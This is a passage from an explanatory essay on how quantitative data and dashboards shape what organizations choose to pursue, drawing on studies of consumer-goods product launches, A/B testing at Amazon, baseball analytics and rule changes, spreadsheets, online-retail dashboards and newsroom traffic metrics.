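Unlike independent scientists, a company can tell one team to search and not hold the first-round loss against it, because its managers benefit from what all five teams earn. The free-riding argument therefore applies best to companies that judge each team separately, and to whole industries in which firms can copy each other. Even where managers coordinate the search, data could still narrow it by making demand for some products easier to see than demand for others.

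### New products in 55 companies

A manufacturer planning another flavor of a popular snack can look up how the existing flavors sell, but it has no such figures for a kind of food that nobody has sold before. *Essays on Data-Driven Product Innovation in Organizations* (Allen, 2023) uses a simulation, checked against real sales data, to show how the way products spread from buyer to buyer can hide demand for novel ones. Collecting early data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a separate study of PC games still in development, Allen found that enthusiastic early users can give signals that don't represent the wider market.

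In *Methodological Pluralism and Innovation in Data-Driven Organizations*, Allen and McDonald (2025) asked how much this affects what companies sell. They matched 3,768 new products from 55 consumer-goods firms, tracked by the market research company NielsenIQ, to the job descriptions in employees' résumés. The descriptions gave them evidence of how much each firm relied on quantitative analysis, such as sales statistics, and on qualitative analysis, such as customer interviews. This neatly avoids having to ask companies whether they are data-driven, since most say they are. But a résumé records what people want a future employer to know about their work, which is not quite the same as how their company chose its products.

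Firms that relied mainly on quantitative analysis tended to have more moderate successes and fewer hits. Those that relied mainly on qualitative analysis launched more novel products, but also more flops. Neither approach alone made much difference to overall sales, because its strengths and weaknesses roughly canceled out. Firms that relied substantially on both had the highest sales and the most hits.

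Allen and McDonald's explanation is that each kind of analysis makes up for what the other misses. A company can use numbers to verify that demand exists and reject ideas that only sounded good in an interview. Qualitative work can reveal potential that has not yet appeared in sales figures, so the company keeps pursuing some unfamiliar ideas. On this account, a quantitative tool narrows a company's choice of products mainly when it is the company's only way of recognizing a good one.

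The pattern fits that account, but a correlation can't establish it. Firms that employ many people of both kinds may be richer or better run, and successful firms can afford more analysts of every sort, so some of the causation may run from sales to analysis. Controls for size or past performance can reduce this problem, but they can't remove differences that nobody measured. Reliance on a type of analysis also varies by firm, not by product, so the evidence rests on 55 firms, however many products they launched. And sales records cover only launched products, so they omit any unusual ideas that analysts rejected early on.

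### A/B tests

Companies can produce data on something new by running an A/B test, which shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. A common worry is that such tests favor small changes. A new button color is easy to build and can be tested within days, while a new kind of service may take a year to build and even longer to show its benefits.

*Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026), one of the few direct studies of what companies choose to test, suggests that the choice depends heavily on how they score the results. Kessler studied tests at Amazon, where he works. Product teams there decide what to test, while a separate team responsible for that part of the customer's experience decides how to evaluate the tests and which features to launch. If the evaluating team takes each measured gain at face value, a product team can do well by running many small,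 imprecise tests, because some will show a large gain by luck. The product team gets credit for that luck, and bold ideas use up resources that could have gone to more tests. In Kessler's model, as the resources needed for each test become very small, teams scored this way end up running as many tests as they can of the least ambitious ideas.

The alternative is to discount each result according to how noisy the test was. If the average true effect is assumed to be zero, the usual formula multiplies the measured gain by σ² / (σ² + τ²), where σ is the spread of true effects across ideas and τ is the typical error of the test. Suppose σ is 1 and two tests both show a gain of 5. If the error in one test is 2, its gain counts as 1. If the error in the other is 0.5, its gain counts as 4. Because teams are no longer rewarded for lucky results, they have a reason to run fewer, more precise tests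 of more ambitious ideas.

One part of Amazon moved to this kind of scoring in 2024. Kessler compared five months before the change with the same five months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15%, and their typical error fell by more than 30%. The estimated spread of true effects rose by around 60% on one of the two main metrics and roughly doubled on the other, though the second estimate is imprecise. In another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring, the number of tests rose and the other two measures hardly changed. Amazon changed its rules for launching features at the same time, so Kessler can't say how much of the shift the scoring caused. A wider spread of effects is also only a rough sign of ambition, since it includes ideas that did unusually badly.

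Small tests can still find big ideas. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) describes earlier research on cases where a few ideas account for most of the value. In those cases, a firm should test many ideas with relatively small samples, because a very large effect will show up even in a rough test. Kessler acknowledges that effects may follow this pattern, and that the reward for noise in his model could then be smaller or larger.

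Among start-ups, A/B testing seems to accompany bigger changes. In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) found that A/B testing was associated with more extreme outcomes, as younger companies failed faster and older ones were more likely to grow large. The later published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports that performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use. The start-ups developed more new products, rather than testing only isolated small changes, and abandoned ideas sooner when the results were bad.

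Testing may not have caused all of these companies' improvement, since they chose when to start and some may have done so because they had just hired a capable manager or were about to expand. Their record is still difficult to reconcile with the view that A/B tests always push companies towards small changes. A start-up may be testing whether anyone wants its product, while a product team at Amazon is adding features to a service that already has plenty of customers.

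## How did baseball's questions change?

Baseball clubs are easier to study than most companies, which rarely let outsiders see how they choose what to work on, because every professional game leaves a public statistical record and journalists have obtained some of the clubs' private files. Over about thirty years, the front offices that choose and pay the players went from asking who looked like a player, to asking who was underpriced, to asking how to improve the players they had. Each new question came with a new way of measuring players, and clubs kept asking the older ones too.

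In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball to a batter, who tries to hit it and reach first base. A player who gets around all four bases scores a run. A team bats until three of its players are out, and does this nine times a game, so it has 27 outs. A pitch is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an imaginary box in front of the batter, or if the batter swings and misses. Three strikes make a strikeout. A batter who doesn't swing at four pitches outside the zone gets a walk, which lets him go to first base without hitting the ball.

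### What the scouting form had room for

Clubs send scouts to watch players and report on them. The Ringer (2019), a sports and culture website, obtained the Cincinnati Reds' scouting database for 1991 to 2003 from a former member of the club's front office. It contains more than 73,000 reports.

The scouts judged hitters on five tools: hitting, hitting with power, running, fielding and throwing. They graded each from 20 to 80, with 50 as the average, and gave amateurs an overall grade for future potential. They also described a player's temperament in a word or two, such as "bulldog" or "timid", and added comments, in which one scout objected to a player's earrings and gold chains. In 2002 a scout wrote that Joey Votto, a high school catcher the Reds had just drafted, was not a major-league prospect, but Votto turned out to be the best hitter in that year's draft.

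The overall grades were only weakly correlated with the value of an amateur's later career (0.15 for pitchers and 0.10 for hitters, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The words for temperament were no better at predicting it. The 13 pitchers whom scouts called timid did about as well as the 188 they called battlers. Scouts also described 4.8% of nonwhite amateur pitchers as "careless", compared with 0.9% of white ones.

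The correlations probably make the scouts look worse than they were. Scouts didn't have to write up players they disliked, so the database omits many of the players they would have graded lowest, and they bunched their grades around the middle of the scale. Both habits weaken a correlation. The Reds also didn't draft players in order of their overall grades. But the former Reds employee said the missing reports also made it very difficult to work out which scouts were good at the job.

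The scouts' form was also an analytics tool, and it did not noticeably change in those 13 years. The standard "five tools" left out plate discipline, the ability to leave bad pitches alone, even though that is how a batter earns walks.

Keith Law, who worked in the Toronto Blue Jays' front office from 2002 to 2006, pushed to add plate discipline to the club's reports. In the last article of the same series, The Ringer (2019) quotes him as saying that if he didn't ask scouts about it, "you may simply not think about it at all." He also hoped the new line would show the scouts what the club valued.

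Toronto's form also weighted the tools badly. The club averaged all five to get an overall grade, so running counted for a fifth, even though the general manager had made clear that he didn't care whether players could run. A fast player with grades of 45 for hitting, 40 for power, 70 for running, and 55 each for fielding and throwing would average 53. A slow player with 60, 55, 30, 45 and 45, in the same order, would average 47. But on hitting and power alone, the slow player would average 57.5 and the fast player 42.5.

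Running may have counted for even more than a fifth in practice. Law told The Ringer that scouts used the whole scale for speed because they could time it with a stopwatch, but hedged on skills they couldn't measure objectively. If most other grades lie between 45 and 55 but running grades range from 20 to 80, running will largely determine who has the highest average, even if nobody at the club prefers fast players.

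Law changed the form deliberately, and everyone who used it could see the change. But the evidence for its effect is his own recollection, which can't show whether Toronto's scouts then made better judgments.

### On-base percentage

In the 1990s, teams still based many decisions on batting average, which is a player's hits divided by his at-bats. Walks don't count as at-bats, so a batter who draws many walks gets no credit for them. On-base percentage is roughly the share of a batter's turns at the plate in which he reaches base by a hit or a walk. Researchers in sabermetrics, the statistical study of baseball, had long argued that on-base percentage was the better measure.

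| | Batter X | Batter Y |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at the plate | 600 | 600 |
| Walks | 30 | 100 |
| At-bats | 570 | 500 |
| Hits | 171 | 135 |
| Batting average | .300 | .270 |
| On-base percentage | .335 | .392 |
| Outs | 399 | 365 |

Player X has the better batting average, but Player Y reaches base 34 more times and so makes 34 fewer outs, more than his team gets in a whole game. On-base percentage is also incomplete, because it counts a walk the same as a home run. Slugging percentage, the total bases a player earns from his hits divided by his at-bats, gives more credit for a home run than for a single but ignores walks.

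Michael Lewis's *Moneyball* (2003) describes how the Oakland Athletics won games on a small budget by buying players whose skills other clubs undervalued. The club's general manager, Billy Beane, could not afford the best players, so he asked which players would add the most wins for each dollar. To answer that question, the club had to look for its rivals' mistakes as well as assess players' abilities.

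Economists can test whether rivals really were making this mistake. If the market prices skills correctly, a dollar spent on on-base percentage should buy as many wins as a dollar spent on slugging. Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, applied this test to players' performance and pay from 1999 to 2004. They compared estimates of how much each skill contributed to winning and how much clubs paid for it. Before *Moneyball* came out, clubs paid too little for on-base percentage relative to slugging, so a club could win more by shifting money from slugging to on-base percentage. In 2004, the year after publication, clubs no longer underpaid for on-base percentage.

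The first result supports Lewis, but the second is harder to accept because many players in 2004 were on contracts they had signed earlier. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* calls the speed of the change surprising and questions whether the method was sound. In *Moneyball Revisited*, Yashiki and Nakazono (2021) repeated the analysis to address a possible bias in the earlier studies, and they present their findings as counter-evidence. The claim that on-base percentage was a better measure than batting average is therefore safer than any claim about exactly how badly clubs mispriced it, or for how long.

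A bargain of this kind disappears when enough buyers know about it. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* points out that clubs can also overcorrect. If they overpay for on-base percentage, a general manager who ignores analytics may do better for a while than one who follows it. A front office that wants underpriced players therefore has to keep changing which skill it looks for. Oakland also missed good players while asking the new question. It passed on Votto seven times in the 2002 draft, which Lewis made famous.

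### Scouts after *Moneyball*

Most general managers hired more scouts, although Lewis had suggested that enlightened ones would fire a lot of theirs. By The Ringer's count, the average club employed 32% more full-time scouts in 2019 than it had a decade earlier, and it had also hired many more analysts. The exception was the Houston Astros, who cut their scouts from 52 in 2016 to 18 in 2019, fewer than half as many as any other club had. Houston stopped sending scouts to watch professional players, except in rare cases, and had analysts study data and high-speed video instead.

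Most clubs also stopped sending scouts to watch upcoming major-league opponents, because statistics and video covered those games well, and expanded their international departments. Even Houston kept most of its remaining scouts for amateur and foreign players, on whom it had less data. Clubs were doing the reverse of the streetlight effect by sending people where data was missing. Other clubs found ways to get more from scouts' reports. Sig Mejdal, an analyst who worked in Houston and St. Louis, described adjusting each scout's grades for habits such as clustering them in the middle before using them in a forecast. He said that scouts still added "tremendous predictive ability" after analysts had extracted what they could from the statistics.

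*Scouting and Scoring* (Simmons, 2019) describes a deeper objection to the story of scouts against statistics, made by the historian Christopher Phillips in a book of the same name. Scouts had been turning players into numbers for years by grading their skills and putting a dollar value on each player. The statistics, in turn, depend on people's judgment. When a fielder fails to stop a ball, for example, an official scorer decides whether to credit the batter with a hit or charge the fielder with an error, and that decision affects the batting average. People also have to collect, clean and check the records before anyone can analyze them.

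Phillips is right that both sides used numbers and judgment, and the Reds' database fits his account well. But a scout's grade for running rates a player's physical ability, while on-base percentage measures how often he has reached base in games. A club that moves from one to the other will draft different players, even if it relied on numbers all along.

### Remaking a pitcher

*Moneyball*-style statistics record how a turn at the plate ended, which depends on the pitcher, the batter, the fielders and luck. From the mid-2000s, clubs could also track the ball. Cameras or radar measure a pitch's speed, spin and path from the hand to the plate, and similar systems measure the speed and angle of the ball as it leaves the bat. A pitcher can now change his grip, throw once, and see within seconds whether the ball moved differently. Before, he might have needed weeks of games to learn whether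 the new grip was better, and even then any improvement might have been luck.

Michael Plassmeyer pitched for the University of Missouri, which installed a radar system called TrackMan before his second season. His fastball traveled at about 90 miles an hour, which was nothing special. But measurements at a private training center showed that it had a high spin rate and would work best near the top of the strike zone. He had always thrown it low, as pitchers traditionally did. He also improved his breaking ball, a pitch that curves, and threw it more often. He allowed about five runs per nine innings over his first two seasons and 3.05 in his third, and the Seattle Mariners drafted him in the fourth round. Someone at the club confirmed to The Ringer that his tracking data were part of the appeal.

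Plassmeyer changed his strength training at the same time, so his improvement can't all be credited to the tracking, and a journalist looking for a good example would naturally pick a success. Still, his case shows what the third question adds. A scout in 1995 would have tried to judge how good he was, while a front office in 2018 could also consider what he might become with different instructions. This makes forecasting harder, because a player's past performance is now a less reliable guide to his future performance.

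Some players do better without the advice. In 2018 the infielder DJ LeMahieu followed his club's suggestion to try hitting the ball at a higher angle, and he hit 15 home runs, his highest total at that point. He went back to his old swing after joining the New York Yankees, and his batting average rose from .276 to .327 in 2019.

### What the winning question left out

LeMahieu makes contact with the ball often, a skill that clubs came to value less. The Chicago Cubs traded him in 2011, after Theo Epstein, one of the best-known executives to use analytics, took over their baseball operations. At the time, clubs wanted patient hitters with power, who strike out more. This made sense for clubs because a strikeout usually hurts the batter's team little more than any other out, and swinging harder produces more home runs. Strikeouts also help the pitcher's team, because the pitcher doesn't have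 to rely on his fielders.

For spectators, though, a strikeout means nobody runs, throws or catches anything difficult. NBC Sports Chicago's *How Epstein, MLB can address 'entertainment value' problem* reports that strikeouts rose from 17.5% of turns at the plate in 2008 to 23% in 2019, and outnumbered hits in each of the three seasons up to 2020. When Epstein left the Cubs that year, he said executives like him had "unwittingly had a negative impact on the aesthetic value of the game."

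His word "unwittingly" fits because no front office had to decide that entertainment didn't matter. It was never part of the question of how to win. A club that wins with dull tactics keeps the wins, while most of the harm from lost interest falls on the sport as a whole. The same kind of incentive kept the five teams in the earlier example from searching for a better project.

Besides analytics, the same account mentions better pitching and new ways of positioning fielders as causes. Teams also valued hard throwing before modern tracking. The Texas Rangers drafted Bobby Witt third overall in 1985 because he threw harder than anyone scouts had seen, although he couldn't reliably throw strikes. The Reds' scouting reports show that the average fastball of pitchers their scouts wanted rose from 90 or 91 miles an hour in the early 1990s to 93 in the early 2000s. Part of that rise may come from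 new radar guns that measured the ball nearer the pitcher's hand, where it is faster.

Tracking made speed and movement easier to train. In December 2024, Major League Baseball published a study of pitchers' injuries based on interviews with more than 200 experts. MLB (2024) concluded that the most significant causes were probably higher velocity, throwing with maximum effort, and the pursuit of "stuff", the movement and spin of a pitch. The average speed of the most common fastball had risen from 91.3 miles an hour in 2008 to 94.2 in 2024. Surgeons performed 104 elbow ligament operations on major- and minor-league pitchers in 2010 and 281 in 2024. Pitchers' total time on the major-league injured list rose from 13,666 days in 2005 to 32,257 in 2024, according to TribLive's report on the study.

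Biomechanical studies have found that the same pitcher puts more stress on his elbow when he throws faster. This physical evidence matters because two trends rising together don't prove a cause, and interviews mostly show what people in the sport believe. The study also found too little evidence for newer explanations, such as a clock that makes pitchers work more quickly, partly because injuries had been rising before the clock arrived.

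One club executive told MLB that his staff couldn't easily quantify a pitcher's mindset or the order of his pitches, but they had his tracking data, so that became the benchmark for training. An orthopedic surgeon described pitchers who miss the strike zone in practice and ask what their spin rate was. That looks like surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal, since spin rate matters only if it helps get batters out.

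Most of the pursuit of velocity is harder to dismiss, because faster pitches are harder to hit. MLB found that professional pitchers know at least some of the danger and think the rewards outweigh it. Some efforts to protect them may have made matters worse. Clubs now take starting pitchers out of games earlier, and a pitcher who expects to leave after 70 pitches has little reason to save his strength. A front office that counts pitches accurately may still miss the increase in effort per pitch.

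### The 2023 rules

A club that sacrificed strikeouts to make its games more entertaining would probably lose more often, but the league could change the incentives for every club at once. Epstein joined the league office as a consultant in 2021 and worked on its new rules, which took effect in 2023.

A clock now gave the pitcher 15 seconds to begin his throw when the bases were empty and 20 seconds when they weren't. Clubs had been crowding their infielders onto one side of the field, using data on where each batter hit the ball. The league now required two infielders on each side of second base. It also enlarged the bases and limited how often a pitcher could interrupt play to keep a runner close to his base. Both changes made it easier to steal a base, which means running to the next one while the pitcher throws to the batter.

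The average nine-inning game shortened from 3 hours 4 minutes in 2022 to 2 hours 40 minutes in 2023. The pitch clock almost certainly caused most of this, because minor league games also became about 25 minutes shorter when the league tried it there. The next table shows the other effects. Its last column uses totals from *StatMuse's MLB league average on bat this regular season (2026)*, which cover the first 1,157 of the season's 2,430 games.

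| | 2022 | 2023 | 2026, to midseason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen bases per game, both teams | 1.02 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Batting average | .243 | .248 | .244 |
| Strikeouts, as share of turns at the plate | 22.4% | 22.7% | 22.0% |

Stolen bases rose by about 40% and mostly stayed up. The larger bases and the limit on interruptions started together, so the totals can't show how much each contributed. Batting average improved slightly in 2023 but had almost returned to its earlier level by the middle of 2026. Strikeouts hardly changed and still outnumbered hits in the first half of the 2026 season, 19,291 to 18,922. Batters put the ball in play, not counting home runs, in only about 65% of turns at the plate.

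The difference makes sense because a rule about time or bases changes what clubs are allowed to do, and they can't train their way around it. The limit on positioning fielders helped batters once they hit the ball, but pitchers still had every reason to keep them from hitting it. The *Miami Herald*'s *Who Holds the Early Advantage in the ABS Era?* reported in May 2026 that batting averages were lower than a year earlier, and attributed the drop far more to pitchers' success at reshaping their pitches than to that season's new rule. Work on the third question, how to remake a player, was still giving pitchers an advantage.

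There are also signs that the skills clubs value have changed again. Verducci (2026), in *Tom Verducci's 10 Big Takeaways That Define the 2026 MLB Season*, writes that the best team in each league built its success on singles, stolen bases and bunts, in which the batter taps the ball softly instead of swinging. The new rules help to explain the stolen bases. Some clubs may also have asked the *Moneyball* question again and found that contact hitters had become cheap. A columnist's view of two successful teams isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

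### Automated ball-strike challenges

Until 2026, a human umpire made the final decision on whether a pitch was a strike. *Baseball Reference's 2026 Major League Baseball* describes how the league introduced an automated system for challenging these calls, after trying it in the minor leagues, in spring training and at the 2025 All-Star Game. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

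The system needs an exact strike zone. According to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, the zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, or about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot player. Umpires had worked with a written definition based on parts of the batter's body, and each applied it a little differently. To automate the call, the league had to replace that judgment with a precise question, the step that Tukey warned could go wrong. The league chose its definition openly and tested it for years.

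Blum (2026) reports in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that the automated ball-strike system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season, and that catchers were far more successful than batters. Players challenge only the calls they think are mistaken, so the figure doesn't mean that umpires got half their calls wrong.

Within months, clubs had begun asking which hitters and catchers challenge correctly. *FanSided's How 100 games of ABS data could change the MLB playoffs (2026)* notes that every club could now get a scouting report on this, which hadn't existed a year before. Baseball Savant publishes how many runs each player's challenges are worth. By the site's calculations, the Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, the most of any club, while the Cleveland Guardians ranked last, losing 13.4.

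Analysts usually estimate that ten extra runs are worth about one win, so the best club at challenges gained fewer than two wins from them in a 162-game season. Several playoff clubs lost runs on their challenges, including the Los Angeles Dodgers and Milwaukee Brewers, the top two in the National League. Challenge skill is new and easy to count, so it may attract more attention than a gain of two wins justifies. But a club can check whether challenges affect its results, and drop the subject if they don't.

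### Why baseball is a favorable case

That check works because everyone in a front office agrees that the club should win games. When Law argued for plate discipline, his opponents could dispute whether it helped a team win, but not the goal itself. The city agency's board had no such standard for weighing speed against public trust.

Baseball clubs also get quick feedback on much of what they do. A regular batter comes to the plate about 600 times a season, and rival clubs play under the same rules, so a front office can see whether another approach works better. Feedback on scouting is slower. Kiley McDaniel, an analyst who worked for four clubs, told The Ringer that the clubs needed at least four or five years to grade a scout's reports on young players. By then the scout might have gotten a promotion or lost his job, and his judgment had probably changed.

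Finally, the league could act on a problem that its clubs had no reason to consider. It was desperate to attract young fans, and it had the authority to bind all 30 clubs. Few companies or public agencies answer to a body with both the motive and the authority to act. Even so, strikeouts rose for well over a decade before the 2023 rules, which have barely reduced them. The league has been even slower to address pitchers' elbow injuries. Its 2024 study recommended considering rules that would reward clubs and pitchers for health and longevity, and called for more research.

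## What do dashboards change in companies and newsrooms?

A baseball club that changes the question it asks of its data can check the standings to see whether the new question is better. An online store can check its sales, which are almost as clear a measure but leave out some things the owner may care about. A newspaper has no comparable measure, because a very important story may have hardly any readers. Dashboards have spread through both online retail and newspapers, but managers were already getting used to quick numerical answers from electronic spreadsheets well before that.

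### The spreadsheet

Dan Bricklin had the idea for VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, in 1978 at Harvard Business School, where he and other students were working out the finances of a merger. On a paper ledger, changing one expense meant recalculating everything that depended on it. Bricklin and the programmer Bob Frankston released VisiCalc late in 1979.

In *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, the journalist Levy (1984) interviewed people whose work spreadsheets had changed. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, would plan a client's billing around an interest rate of 15%, and the client would ask what would happen at 18%. A spreadsheet cut the time Jackson needed to redo the plan from 20 hours to 15 minutes.

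When a question takes 20 hours to answer, people ask it only if they have a strong reason to. Archie Barrett, who worked for the House Armed Services Committee, said he barely had time to add up the totals before he had a spreadsheet. With one, he could ask what would happen if the government ordered fewer tanks, or more. Being able to consider more options seems like a clear improvement.

The spreadsheet also changed what people had to show to win an argument. Frankston observed that people used to guess but now "feel obligated to run the numbers." He said that when two people negotiate in front of a spreadsheet and one points to the figures, the other can't reply that there is "something I can't quite point to." A member of the city agency's board who cared about public trust but had no score for it would have the same problem.

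Levy retells the story of Maxwell, a restaurant owner deciding whether to pay for a costly renovation. He ran 15 scenarios, including one in which he invested the money elsewhere. Even in the best one, he could earn nearly as much from a money market fund as from his restaurant. He had started by asking whether to renovate, and now he had to ask whether to own a restaurant at all. He dropped the renovation but kept the restaurant because he loved the work.

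Maxwell had no boss to satisfy, but an executive who ignored such a clear result might risk her career. Levy worried what executives would do with other questions that had become easy to ask, such as how much the company would gain by dropping its pension plan. He doesn't describe a company that dropped its plan because of such a calculation, and many of the people he interviewed were enthusiasts or worked for software companies. His essay is good evidence that people began to ask new questions, but weaker evidence of how often they acted on the answers.

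### A dashboard for online stores

*The Value of Descriptive Analytics* (Berman and Israeli, 2022) uses sales records from more than 1,500 online retailers that adopted the same dashboard at different times. The dashboard was descriptive, meaning it reported what had happened and left the retailer to decide what to do. After adoption, average weekly revenue rose by 4% to 10%, but only among retailers that used the dashboard.

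To estimate the dashboard's effect on sales, the researchers needed to know what the retailers would have earned without it. Comparing a store's sales before and after adoption isn't enough, because online shopping may have been growing anyway. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the sales growth of similar stores without the dashboard over the same period. If an adopter's weekly sales grew by 12% and those of comparable stores by 6%, the dashboard's estimated effect would be six percentage points.

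Stores that buy dashboards may not be comparable to those that don't, because the buyers may be stores that were already growing. Synthetic difference-in-differences therefore gives some non-adopting stores more weight than others, so that the weighted group was growing at about the same rate as the adopters before they adopted. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the later ones. The comparison stores need not be the same size as the adopters, as long as their sales were moving in parallel.

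An earlier draft of the paper, Berman and Israeli (2020), gives more detail about the stores, though it used a smaller sample and a different method, and estimated the gain at 13% to 20%. Most of the businesses were small, with median annual revenue of $246,000. Nearly all of them already used Google Analytics, so the study measures the effect of a better dashboard on stores that already had analytics. Before adoption, the median store took in about $3,700 a week, so the published estimate amounts to about $150 to $370 more a week for a store of that size.

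Berman and Israeli could also see who logged in. About one retailer in ten signed up and never did. The draft compares what changed in the two groups:

| After adoption | Used the dashboard | Never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tools for personalization and for finding new customers | More | More |
| Number of sales | Rose | No clear change |
| Revenue from repeat customers | Rose | No clear change |
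| Total revenue | Rose | No clear change |

Personalization tools adapt the site to returning visitors or show advertisements to past visitors. The published paper adds software for managing customer relationships to these tools. It concludes that neither prices nor better advertising explains the gain, and that the pattern fits retailers adding such tools and using the dashboard to get more out of them.

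The comparison with non-users helps to address the possibility that something other than the dashboard caused the growth. For example, a store might hire a better manager in the same month that it buys a dashboard. If the manager caused the growth, sales should rise whether or not anyone looks at the dashboard. But a better manager is also more likely to look at it. The draft's finding that retailers that used the dashboard more had larger gains has the same weakness, and Berman and Israeli accept that they can't completely rule out other changes made at the same time. The results for non-users are also less precise because there were few of them.

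### Did the stores ask new questions?

Suppose a store installs software that recommends products to returning visitors. An owner who sees only total sales can't easily tell whether the software is working, because sales change for many reasons. A dashboard that separates new customers from repeat ones lets her ask whether people are coming back more often, and whether the software is worth keeping. Berman and Israeli suggest in their draft that dashboards let marketers "extend the range of actions they can take" in this way.

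This is plausible, but non-users added the same kinds of tools, so looking at the dashboard doesn't seem to be what led stores to consider them. Users probably gained a better way of judging a decision that other stores were making too, which is close to the usual view that a tool only improves the answer. One report on the dashboard did recommend actions, but its advice was things like reducing the cost of winning customers by some percentage, and retailers looked at it less than any other report.

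There is also little sign that the dashboard narrowed what the stores sold. Users sold a wider variety of products after adopting it, and in the draft their sales became less concentrated on a few items. This is evidence against the fear that owners with a sales chart will push only their bestsellers. It doesn't show whether they will develop unfamiliar products, an area where consumer-goods firms that relied mainly on numbers tended to fall short.

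The study's figures, including revenue, also don't measure what a store lost if its owners neglected other work, such as improving products or training staff. It is also uncertain whether the extra sales were profitable. The draft puts the dashboard's fee at generally less than 1% of a retailer's revenue. If a store keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar, a 4% rise in sales would earn it only 0.8% of its revenue, which might not cover the fee, let alone the other tools. A 10% rise would earn it 2%, which is more than the fee.

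The draft found clear gains among smaller retailers and little or none among larger ones. In a small business, the person who reads the dashboard may also set the whole agenda. Larger organizations divide those jobs, and in newsrooms much depends on who can see the numbers.

### What journalists looked at before

A newspaper's front page shows the public what its editors consider important. Every day, they choose which events to report and which to put at the top. If a dashboard changes those choices, it changes the product.

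For most of the twentieth century, journalists knew little about their readers and didn't try very hard to learn more. *When it comes to chasing clicks* (Christin, 2014) quotes the historian Robert Darnton, who worked at *The New York Times* in the 1960s: "We really wrote for one another." Before traffic figures arrived, reporters were trying to impress colleagues and bosses who had interests and blind spots of their own, so the figures did not replace a neutral standard of importance.

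### Chartbeat's dial

For *The Traffic Factories* (2015), the sociologist Caitlin Petre spent five months observing Chartbeat, which sold dashboards to newsrooms. Its clients included 80% of the most visited publishers in the United States. Petre also interviewed staff at two of these clients, Gawker Media and *The New York Times*.

Chartbeat's staff knew that journalists distrusted clicks. Their new dashboard prominently displayed how long people spent reading and how often they came back, which they thought would reward serious work. But many users mostly watched a speedometer-like dial that showed how many people were on the site at that second. An employee admitted that the dial, and the underlying worry about traffic, had gotten the company into newsrooms.

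Chartbeat's dial stopped at the number of visitors the client had paid to track. One client with a limit of 2,000 told the company that when the dial showed 1,999, her team imagined the real figure might be 2,450 or 5,150. An employee called the product "broken, but in a fun way" when explaining why Chartbeat did not show her a more accurate number, although it could have.

Chartbeat also chose not to recommend stories. Its employees often repeated an anecdote about a rival's software, which had recommended that *The Sun*, a British tabloid, place Katy Perry above the election of a new pope. The editor overruled it because he thought the pope was far more important. Chartbeat's staff concluded that editors would reject a tool that openly took over their decisions. A dial that makes no suggestions avoids this objection, even if people then spend the day trying to raise its reading.

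### Gawker and *The New York Times*

Gawker Media ran a group of blogs on subjects from sports to video games. A screen in its office, the Big Board, ranked stories by how many people were reading them, and a second display ranked the writers. Each blog had a monthly growth target and earned a bonus for beating it. The company also expected each writer's pay to stay below $20 per 1,000 unique visitors the writer brought in, so someone earning $5,000 a month needed at least 250,000 visitors.

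Dashboards changed what people wrote. Writers could list the subjects that reliably did well, such as unhinged letters from brides and videos of animal friendships. The editor of one blog told a writer to cover the final episode of a television series first thing in the morning, adding "I don't care what you write," after the writer's short post about the end of the series had drawn a surprising number of readers.

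Traffic was also hard to predict, so Gawker's writers posted as often as they could. One compared this to buying lottery tickets and said it left him less time for longer stories that needed reporting. Those stories could disappear without anyone rejecting them. Editors said they were happy to get one, but then had to think about how to make up for the lost traffic.

Gawker's managers found it hard to add a goal they couldn't measure. They wanted writers to have real conversations with readers in the comments, and told them to reply to comments on at least 80% of their posts. Writers told Petre it was easy to meet the target by replying "great point!" Real conversations would have taken time away from posting and put the traffic bonus at risk. Many writers also dreaded the comments, where women and people of color in particular faced harassment.

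*The New York Times* used Chartbeat too, though a more basic version for most of the period. It didn't let most reporters see the tool. Editors feared that reporters would chase frivolous subjects, misread the figures, or use them to challenge editors' decisions. One editor complained that reporters would ask him to move their stories to the homepage when those stories topped the public list of most-emailed articles.

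Editors with access used the figures mainly to support what they had already decided. One had assigned three reporters to a World Series game, two for the printed paper and one for the baseball blog. The blogger was unhappy, so the editor asked for traffic data to show him that he would have more readers on the blog than in the paper. Another editor told Petre, "If I need to prove a point, I go there."

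The *Times* kept Chartbeat away from reporters, but it still rewarded them for the number of their stories that appeared on the printed front page. A former reporter said this was the only figure in her annual review, even though her job was entirely digital. The metric drew reporters' attention to print at a time when the paper needed more work for its website.

Traffic also mattered more in some parts of the *Times* than in others. It hardly affected the choice of print stories, but it was a major consideration when editors decided which blogs to close and which interactive features to build. An interactive feature could take many hours of work, so it had to attract enough readers to justify the effort.

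Petre's comparison shows that buying a dashboard doesn't by itself determine how a company changes, but it can't show which difference between the two companies mattered most. Gawker paid people for traffic, but it was also younger and attracted competitive people, while the *Times* was family-controlled and had a long tradition of editors' authority. Her evidence is also weaker for the *Times*, where she could interview people but not watch them work.

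### New York and Paris

That limitation matters because journalists don't always describe their habits accurately. Christin watched them at their desks and found that many who said they didn't care about traffic almost always checked whether their articles were among the ten most read. Some managed the pressure by, for example, writing one piece of clickbait for every five articles.

*Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) compares a news website in New York with one in Paris. Christin expected the French writers to care less about clicks because their government subsidizes the press heavily. She found the opposite, although both newsrooms used the same software, according to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018). The French writers fixated on clicks because they saw them as a sign of their influence on public debate. The Americans treated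 traffic as a technical game that had little to do with their worth as journalists.

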